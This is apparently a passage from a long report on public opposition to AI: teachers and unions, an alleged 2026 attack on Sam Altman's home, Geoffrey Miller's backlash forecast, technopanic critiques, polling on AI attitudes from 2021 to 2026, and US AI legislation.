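New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023 over concerns about cheating, and lifted the ban four months later. Since then most refusal in education has come from individual teachers, and the profession as a whole has not taken a side. Some teachers went back to handwritten exams. In 2025 more than a thousand educators signed an open letter saying they would not use generative AI for teaching or marking. The same year, the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big teaching unions, announced an AI training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

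Office workers have seldom gone on strike over AI, but unions have begun to negotiate contract clauses about it. The contract for Politico's journalists required 60 days' notice and human oversight of AI in newsgathering. Managers published AI-written summaries of political events without following these terms, and an arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. That month, more than a thousand Amazon employees signed a letter, most of them anonymously, objecting to the company's rush to develop AI and to its effect on jobs and the climate.

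Refusal of this kind is hard to count, because someone who avoids a chatbot leaves no record. It has also done the industry little harm so far. When a start-up called Friend put advertisements for an AI pendant across the New York subway in 2025, people scrawled insults on so many of them that the graffiti became news, and the founder seemed delighted with the publicity.

### Threats and attacks

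Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026 a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary device, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, and alleges that he had travelled to California to kill Altman. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney separately charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson. A court has yet to decide on these allegations.

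The suspect had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint cited in Daily Sabah's *Man attacking home of OpenAI boss charged with attempted murder*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley responded by accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence. The accusation has some merit, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that ordinary rules no longer apply. But Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so if a warning counts as incitement whenever a violent person believes it, the companies' own leaders are guilty of incitement too.

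In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors after hearing that a man associated with StopAI might want to hurt employees. StopAI said he had assaulted a fellow member and renounced non-violence, and that it had expelled him and warned the police. Yudkowsky has argued that individual violence would achieve nothing, because other companies would continue the work. PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law.

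Crowds have also burned self-driving cars, in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Los Angeles crowds were protesting against immigration raids, not AI, and the cars happened to be nearby.

### Geoffrey Miller's forecast of a moral backlash

In May 2023 Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, entered an essay contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. He thought most forecasters considered how hard AGI was to build but ignored how the public might react, and assumed that money and talent would keep arriving. Miller expected the public to turn against AI so strongly that the field would lose both.

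He named three main triggers. The first was unemployment, especially among lawyers, journalists, programmers and other educated people, who would have the time and skill to organise. He expected this within five to twenty years. The second was sex, including pornographic deepfakes and artificial companions, which he thought would disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. The third was violence, such as terrorists using AI drones or hacking self-driving cars. He argued that decades of science fiction had prepared people to fear AI, so campaigners would only have to connect that fear to something in the news.

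The original part of Miller's forecast is that moral stigma would hold AI back. He thought people treat harmful things as evil and shun anyone associated with them. Once AI research was stigmatised, researchers would struggle to find dates, friends or flats, and would move to other kinds of software. Investors would drop AI as many had dropped tobacco, and lawyers, banks and chip suppliers would stay away for fear of being stigmatised too. Laws would come last, and would work because ordinary people, convinced that building AGI was wicked, would report anyone who tried. Miller therefore thought stigma could restrain AGI development in a way that a treaty alone could not, in China as well as America.

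Miller correctly predicted that a large, peaceful opposition would form, when most forecasts about AI ignored the possibility. Jobs have been one of its main themes, and the issue provoked opposition earlier than he expected, since Hollywood's writers went on strike before AI had replaced many of them. Sexual images have also caused outrage. In January 2026 several governments investigated or blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users used it to undress women and children in photographs. However, the outrage was directed at one company and one feature and did not spread to AI researchers.

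The opponents who have stopped the most investment are worried about power, water and noise, none of which is on Miller's list of triggers. The omission affects how the backlash works, because a family in Ohio can vote against a data centre for these reasons without thinking that the engineers inside are wicked, and its members may use chatbots themselves.

The stigma has mostly not appeared. In 2025 Meta offered some AI researchers pay worth more than $100 million, and the biggest technology companies spent over $300 billion on buildings and equipment, most of it for AI. Banks and law firms compete for these companies' business. The closest thing to Miller's boycott by suppliers is the shortage of towns willing to provide land, but companies can usually find one.

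One reason is probably that Miller compared AI with things most people never used, such as human cloning and chemical weapons. These became taboo without anyone having to give up a convenience. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, and people find it hard to shun a company whose product they rely on. Tobacco is a closer comparison, since smokers kept smoking as the industry's reputation collapsed. But that stigma took decades to reduce sales much, and cigarettes, unlike AI, were not improving every few months. Miller's deadline is 2043, so his forecast could still come true. It would have to do so before AGI arrives, though, and so far the industry has grown much faster than the stigma.

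One reader who agreed with Miller worried that people were embarrassed to admit they feared for their jobs, and might admit it only when AI was nearly able to replace everyone. By then, the reader wrote, strikes would be useless because nobody would need the strikers. Hollywood's writers had leverage when they went on strike in 2023 because AI could not yet write a decent series.

Miller also hoped for just enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades without anyone getting hurt. The same reader doubted that anyone could control public anger so precisely, and thought campaigners should speak plainly and leave the blame for any violence with the people who commit it. Their disagreement was hypothetical until April 2026.

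### The charge of panic

Many people in and around the industry think the opposition rests on exaggeration. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this view. Weiss-Blatt studies technology journalism, and her co-authors work for think tanks that favour light regulation. They define a technopanic as an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They accept that AI can do real harm and that many critics argue calmly. They object to threat inflation, which they think crowds out sensible discussion and pushes politicians towards rules that would block useful inventions.

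One account traces the panic about AI through the press. In late 2022 reporters wrote about copyright and cheating. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The open letters followed that spring, and by June Time had put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. According to this account, newspapers competed for the most alarming headline and gave extinction more attention than other risks.

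The paper lists warning signs such as religious language, constant references to *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping control of research, and failure to discuss the drawbacks of such control. Its first example is Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, in which he wrote that states enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Another is magazine editor Michael Cuenco's call for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

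The complaint about lost benefits is fair, because anyone who wants to stop AI for decades should say what happens to the patients it might have helped, as Max More demanded of Bill Joy. But most of the signs concern tone, and people can describe a real danger in overheated language. The references to films don't show whether superintelligence would be safe. Yudkowsky proposed an airstrike only as a last resort to enforce an international agreement. The proposal follows fairly directly from his belief that everyone will otherwise die, so critics need to show that this belief is wrong.

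Campaigners reply that the alarm came from within the field. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the danger. Later that year Katja Grace's group surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. A survey of opinion cannot show that the risk is real, and the researchers who replied may have been more worried than the rest, but the result makes it hard to argue that the press invented the fear.

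Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's first deep learning group, makes a different accusation. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he objects to organisations that test messages on the public to find which ones turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group which, in his summary, found that warnings of extinction largely failed, AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and job losses and harm to children moved people to act. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not those who switch to whichever fear is most effective. He includes in the latter group AI companies that talk up the danger to hamper free competing models.

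Ng's test of sincerity is a good one, since a group founded to prevent extinction should expect questions if it campaigns mainly about water. But companies and political parties test messages all the time, and a message that tests well may still be true. Residents of Boxtown noticed the turbines themselves, without any message testing. Ng thinks data centres are far better than the public believes because they are very efficient for the work they do. That may be true for the environment as a whole, but a household's bill depends on how much electricity a centre takes from the local grid, however efficiently the centre uses it.

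The two accusations are also hard to reconcile. Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors blame talk of extinction for the public mood, while Ng cites evidence that such talk had little effect on it. If Ng is right, most of the recent opposition has other causes, and calmer newspaper coverage would not have prevented it.

### Brian Merchant and the Luddites

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written about the Luddites' loss of autonomy, defends the name "Luddite", which others use as an insult. His book *Blood in the Machine* came out in September 2023, as the Hollywood writers' strike was ending. He thinks illustrators, app-based drivers and Hollywood writers are fighting for the same reasons the Luddites did and should be proud of the name.

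Textile machines eventually made everyone richer, which is the usual answer to Merchant. But British wages grew very slowly for several decades while output per worker rose, so many of the people who lost their trades never benefited. This supports Merchant's case on fairness, but it does not show that the workers of 1812, or illustrators today, could have kept their trades by resisting.

His comparison fits the writers, who accepted AI on their own terms. Artists who want nothing to do with image generators are more like the croppers of Yorkshire, who opposed a machine that did their whole job. The comparison hardly fits PauseAI, whose fear that AI might kill everyone has no parallel among the Luddites.

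### Where the campaigns part

AI's opponents object to different things, so satisfying one group may not satisfy another. If a company proved its superintelligence perfectly safe, most of PauseAI's members would have what they wanted, but it would still be a disaster for an illustrator or a junior lawyer if it did all their work. The people of Tucson would have little to complain about if a company trained a dangerous model in an empty desert, with its own solar panels and no need for water, but PauseAI would be as frightened as ever.

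The groups have quarrelled over this from the start. When the Future of Life Institute published its letter in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers whose work it cited replied that imaginary future minds were a distraction from harm that companies were already doing, such as taking people's work without permission and exploiting low-paid workers. Merchant argued in a newspaper column that month that talk of an all-powerful AI was good advertising for the companies selling it. Campaigners who warn of human extinction find this argument maddening, because they want the product banned.

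The groups also differ in whether money could settle their complaints. A novelist can settle for $3,000 a book, and a town can settle for lower bills or a guarantee from the developer, as Perry, Ohio, required in one of its ballot measures, but no payment would satisfy someone who expects AI to kill them. Labour is also split, since the screenwriters want limits on AI and the pipefitters want to build its data centres.

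Residents and campaigners against extinction can still help one another without agreeing. Whatever the voters' reasons, a moratorium on data centres makes computing power scarcer, which slightly helps anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. Matthew Barnett warned against such alliances in 2022, arguing that a rule designed for another purpose may do nothing about the dangerous part of AI. A local ban has that weakness because it treats a centre that trains the most powerful models the same as one that stores holiday photographs, and the company can train its model in the next state. A local limit is enough for residents but not for campaigners against extinction, who need one that applies everywhere.

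## What surveys show about how many people are worried, and why, 2021 to 2026

Few people who dislike AI join a protest, so surveys are the only way to count the rest. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys of American adults from March to October 2026. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Roser, who founded the data website Our World in Data, had expected the wording of the questions to matter more than it did.

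| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad for society: 57% | Good for society: 42% |

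The other two surveys had similar results. Gallup and Bentley University questioned 3,270 people in May, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania questioned 1,320 in June and July.

### How to read these polls

The negative share in the table hardly varies, but the positive share runs from 9 to 42 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the middle option. Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. Gallup offered a middle answer too, and also found only 9 per cent on the positive side. Ipsos made people choose between good and bad, and nearly all the extra answers were "good". People with mixed views of AI may therefore mostly favour it when they have to choose, but this is only a guess, because the pollsters asked different people different questions, and a person can think AI is good for society without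 being excited about it.

In March, Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions. According to Texas Scorecard, 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited. Those add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent must have been both.

Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four used panels recruited at random, mostly by writing to random addresses. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, as YouGov's 2018 survey for Zhang and Dafoe did. Some people who join these panels answer carelessly or make things up, and the pollster can't fix that by adjusting for age and education. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question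 to its random panel, 3 per cent agreed.

A random sample still has a margin of error, which for Pew's June survey was plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. The margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for question wording, which can change a result by far more.

It also helps to know who paid for a poll, because a sponsor mainly influences what the pollster asks and which results go in the headline. In January 2025 Google's president of global affairs announced in *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (Walker, 2025) that attitudes were becoming more positive as more people used AI. Ipsos had surveyed 21,000 people in 21 countries with Google. A later Google report found that 33 per cent of Americans were more excited than concerned, almost four times Pew's figure. The gap may reflect wording rather than dishonesty. Google's report contrasts excitement about AI's "possibilities"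 with concern about its risks, whereas Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which sounds less exciting. Ipsos also ran the ABC News survey, which was among the more pessimistic. Polls from groups that campaign against AI call for the same caution as Google's.

### The jump in 2023

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021, in almost the same words, whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the dates and results.

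| Pew survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew's 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Pew dropped this wording the next year and the result hardly changed, so the wording probably made little difference.

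Nearly all the increase in concern happened in less than eight months, between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks at the time of the December survey, and Americans were no more worried than they had been a year earlier. By August they had heard about the Bing chatbot's disturbing conversation with a columnist, the letter asking for a six-month pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the statement on extinction and the Hollywood strikes. Many had also tried a chatbot. An annual survey can't separate these causes, so the 14-point rise could reflect alarming newspaper coverage or what people had seen the machines do. The big fights over data centres came too late to explain it.

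The share of Americans who told Pew they were worried about AI has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023, and the differences are within the margin of error. Over those three years, AI improved enormously and local groups against data centres multiplied. The organised opposition of 2025 and 2026 therefore seems to have drawn on existing worry, and could not have been forecast from Pew's trend alone.

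The question measures which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is, so a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is furious in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Answers to other questions did change in the past year. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share expecting more harm than good from AI in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in Quinnipiac's 2025 poll to 55 per cent in 2026. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years. In the Ipsos survey, 17 per cent called AI extremely bad for society and only 2 per cent called it extremely good.

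### Do Americans expect AI to kill everyone?

In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 73 per cent in all. A month later, only 33 per cent of people in the Ipsos survey saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

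Both figures can be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, the median answer in Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, would count towards Quinnipiac's 73 per cent, but might well not count towards the 33 per cent who see a high risk. Similarly, a passenger who heard that a plane had a 5 per cent chance of crashing would be very concerned about boarding it, but would still expect it to land. Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easier to be counted as concerned. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, "could potentially" covers almost any chance, "future" sets no date, and the 73 per cent includes people who are only "somewhat concerned".

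Two other polls worded their questions differently. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. YouGov asked Americans about technology in general, and 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race.

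| What people were asked to accept | Share |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
| Concern that some technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| A high risk of human extinction due to AI (Ipsos) | 33% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely (*The Argument*) | 27% |

Far fewer people were worried in the YouGov poll than in the Quinnipiac poll, even though YouGov's question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons. Much of the difference is probably due to wording, since Quinnipiac asked about what "could potentially threaten" and YouGov asked about what "will".

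Roser takes the 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk of AI threatening humanity's survival. That is fair if any risk counts, but a quarter to a third is a better estimate of the share who think the danger is large. Even this may be an overestimate, because "high risk" can mean a high probability or just one that is too high for comfort.

### What people worry about

The October survey asked about possible consequences as AI grows, and ABC News reports the share of respondents who saw a high risk of each.

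| Possible consequence | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranks first among the worries, and it is the one most like something people have already experienced. Worry about jobs is spread evenly, with majorities in every age and income group. Losing the ability to decide for oneself ranks close behind jobs. Few of the early forecasters mentioned it, and people under 50 worry about it more than older people do.

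This ranking reflects how likely people think each harm is, not how much it matters to them. Someone who sees a high risk of extinction presumably minds that more than a hacked password. People also seem to use these questions partly to express a general opinion of AI. Only 34 per cent thought there was a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, although it has been doing that for millions of people for years. If respondents are that reluctant to acknowledge a benefit they can see, some of those who call extinction a high risk may be expressing dislike of AI rather than making a forecast.

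People also raise fears of losing control without pollsters suggesting them. GZERO Media (2026) describes a global poll from June in which many respondents wrote or spoke of AI that "takes control". Lost jobs and misuse by bad actors were also among the most common worries.

Polls agree closely on jobs. When Pew asked what AI would lead to in the United States over the next 20 years, 71 per cent of respondents said fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and 5 per cent said more jobs. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll (2026) found that 70 per cent thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities. People who work on AI are much more optimistic. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 per cent of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public.

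Americans now oppose data centres about as widely as they worry about losing jobs to AI. In the October survey, about two-thirds opposed building new ones anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own communities. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre where they lived. Of those opposed, 72 per cent mentioned electricity costs and 64 per cent water use, much the same complaints residents raise at council meetings.

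### The young grow warier

The share of people in Pew's surveys who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but that total combines two large shifts in opposite directions. McClain and Park (2026) break down the share by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
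| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The fall among the older group has continued every year, but it has received less attention than the rise among the young. Results for one age group are less precise than the national total, so a change of two or three points means little, but changes of 12 or 13 points are hard to attribute to chance.

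In 2021 a quarter of under-30s were more excited than concerned about AI, a larger share than in any other age group. By 2026 that share had fallen to 11 per cent. Work is one likely reason, since under-30s have most of their careers ahead of them, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. It can't be the only reason, because people aged 30 to 64 are just as pessimistic about jobs. McClain and Park add that young adults largely expect AI to make creativity and connection with other people harder to come by. Most of them use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it.

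Whether the young are now the most hostile group depends on the question. In the Ipsos survey, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 per cent of those 40 and over. McClain (2026) also found in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults were the most likely to expect AI to have a negative effect, both on society and on themselves. But on Pew's question about AI in daily life, people aged 65 and over are at least as concerned as young adults, and only 4 per cent are mainly excited.

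This is awkward for anyone who expects opposition to die out with the people who remember life before AI.

### Using it more and liking it less

Americans have taken up AI quickly, but their opinion of it has stayed low or worsened. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. In the same Pew survey, from February 2026, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good.

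In Quinnipiac's March poll, at least 28 per cent of adults had used AI and also expected it to do more harm than good. The poll found that 27 per cent had never used AI, so about 73 per cent had, and 55 per cent expected more harm than good. Those two groups add up to 128 per cent, so they must overlap by at least 28 points. The earlier figures of 49 and 40 per cent do not show that the same people use AI and dislike it, because they add up to less than 100 and the two groups might not overlap.

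People can use AI without liking it, just as they use email at work without admiring it, and an employee whose manager expects AI-written reports has little choice. The Next Web reports that 21 per cent of American workers use AI in their jobs, up from 16 per cent in 2024, and that far more workers are worried than hopeful about where this leads. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60 per cent said they were not interested, so cost or difficulty had not kept most of them away.

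Somewhat more people also say AI is bad for society than say it is bad for them personally. In the Ipsos survey, 57 per cent called it bad for society and 49 per cent called it bad for them personally, while 50 per cent called it good for them. In Pew's February survey, 40 per cent were negative about its effect on society and 31 per cent about its effect on themselves.

The gap is much wider for jobs. Seventy per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would reduce job opportunities, while TechSpot reports that 30 per cent of employed people worried about AI making their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out in it. The two answers are compatible. If AI eliminated three jobs in ten, the 70 per cent of workers who kept theirs would have been right both to feel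 safe and to expect fewer jobs. Wishful thinking may still explain part of the gap. Workers' worry about their own jobs has grown from 21 per cent a year earlier, when Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in its headline that workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

Someone who finds AI useful but thinks it is bad for the country has a reason to support regulation but little reason to cancel a subscription, so a boycott like the one against genetically modified food in Europe is less likely.

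### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI's effect on jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality in most of them. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 46 per cent of adults in the median country expected AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years, 9 per cent expected more, 13 per cent expected little difference and 25 per cent were unsure. South Korea and Australia were highest, with 76 per cent expecting fewer jobs, and the United States came third. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected gains than losses, by 27 per cent to 26.

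The median is the middle result when all 37 countries are ranked. It gives Greece as much weight as India, so it is not the opinion of the average person worldwide.

Across 37 countries, a median of 37 per cent of adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, well below the American figure. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reported a median of 34 per cent across 25 countries in 2025. The three-point rise may come from Pew surveying a different set of countries. In the 2025 survey, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned, compared with only 16 per cent in South Korea.

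South Korea had the least worried public of 2025, and in 2026 it tied for the highest share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs. Opinion there may have soured in a year, but people can also expect fewer jobs without being very upset about it, particularly in a country whose working-age population is shrinking. Either way, forecasters can't infer hostility to AI directly from expectations about employment.

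Five days after Pew published its report, Gallup published one that seemed to show the opposite. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The two polls may have covered different countries, but the contrast is probably mainly due to the questions. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, and a person can feel positive about something that worries them. Some of Gallup's other results also leave out people who had never heard of AI. The gap between what people expect AI to do for them and for society exists well beyond America. In 25 countries, most adults who knew of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but a majority expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

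Even so, Gallup found plenty of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Gallup and Microsoft are partners in a larger project to ask about AI in more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe the project and stress how hard it is to write a question that means the same thing where nearly everyone has heard of AI and where few people have.

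Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North America and Europe are more sceptical. In Google's report, 69 per cent of respondents in both India and Mexico are more excited than concerned. Many international polls of this kind rely on people who are online, who in poorer countries are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than the rest of the population, so enthusiasm there may be somewhat lower than it looks.

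Optimism about AI products may have peaked. Worldwide, the share of people who thought these products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, though 52 per cent said the products made them nervous. Ipsos (2026) then found that the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks had fallen in 17 of the 28 countries it polled in both 2025 and 2026.

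The reason people in rich countries are gloomier about AI is not settled. GZERO Media points to fears that AI will replace white-collar and entry-level workers, who make up more of the workforce in those countries. Another reason is that many people in poorer countries are undecided. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people were unsure how AI would affect jobs than expected it to destroy them.

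### Does knowing more make people calmer?

If fear of AI is a panic, it should be strongest among people who know least about AI and fade as they learn more. Yudkowsky assumed something like this in 2001 when he blamed future disapproval on technophobia and misinformation. Critics of an "AI technopanic" blame exaggerated headlines.

Some evidence fits the panic theory. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, people with less education and people who used the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. But in the 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to worry about its effect on employment, and in many middle-income countries richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. Comparisons between countries also don't fit the theory,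 since the most worried publics tend to be rich and well educated.

None of these comparisons shows that knowledge changes anyone's mind, because people who like technology tend to be the first to learn about it, as Dan Kahan argued about nanotechnology. AI experts know far more than the public and are far more hopeful about AI's effect on work, but they also chose the field and earn their living from it. They still worry about some things, as the researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction shows.

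Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel directly tested how knowledge of AI affects willingness to use it in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). Across several studies, people who understood less about AI were typically more willing to use it. The researchers traced this to a sense of magic, since a poem written by a machine is more impressive to someone who doesn't know how the machine produced it. People can be willing to use AI and still fear it, so this does not refute the panic theory outright, but it does make it unlikely that teaching people how AI works would produce widespread enthusiasm.

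In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits, so they could test whether the headlines caused changes in concern. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

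The first result supports the critics of the press, at least for the few minutes after someone reads a headline. The second is evidence against the claim by Timnit Gebru and other researchers that talk of future minds is a distraction. It also suggests that most of the public's complaints would remain if the press stopped mentioning extinction.

The biggest problem with the panic theory is timing. Americans knew least about AI in 2021, when they were also least concerned. Alarming coverage may have caused the jump in concern in 2023, but if the theory were right, three years of everyday use should then have brought concern back down. Something like that has happened only among people aged 50 to 64.

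## AI in parties, elections and laws, 2023 to 2026

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many will probably take their opinions from politicians they already trust. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that opinion on many public questions forms this way. When both parties' leaders agree, people who follow politics closely move towards the leaders' position. When the leaders disagree, these voters mostly accept their own side's arguments, and the two parties' supporters move apart. People who ignore politics hardly change their views in either case.

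Experiments support the idea. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published studies in which American students read about a welfare programme that was either generous or harsh. Without a party label, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. Once Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they mostly backed their party's programme, even when they would otherwise have disliked it. They also denied that the label had influenced them. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative alternative. On average, Republicans became more favourable to whichever policy they heard he supported.

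No well-known experiment seems to have put party labels on AI policies in the same way. Kahan's work on nanotechnology comes closest, since it found that people sided with experts who appeared to share their values. Opinions on AI policy ought to be at least as easy to sway as opinions on welfare, because most people have thought less about AI. Data centres may be different, because people who live near one can judge the noise for themselves without relying on a politician's view.

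### Agreement in Congress, and few laws

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. That September the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a joint plan for an independent body to issue licences and for people harmed by AI to be able to sue the companies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, organised nine closed forums on AI that autumn with another Democratic senator and two Republican senators. The four senators' report of May 2024 recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and left most of the rules to Senate committees, which did not produce a general AI law.

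In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bill Hibbard had proposed the same general kind of computing threshold in 2003. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

Congress did agree on one narrow harm when it passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, the kind of broad coalition that Geoffrey Miller had expected sexual uses of AI to create. The act punishes people who publish the images and requires websites to remove them, but it does not limit how anyone develops AI. Mousicos (2026) wrote in *Superintelligent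 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* on 30 October that Congress had still passed no AI laws, which is correct if that means laws about AI in general.

### The fight over state laws

Congress did so little that states wrote their own rules. In 2024 California's Democratic legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, and Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Republicans in Texas and Utah also passed AI laws.

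AI companies complained that they might soon have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In May 2025 House Republicans put a clause in Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill passed the House by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for it, then said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. A group of Republican governors also objected. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

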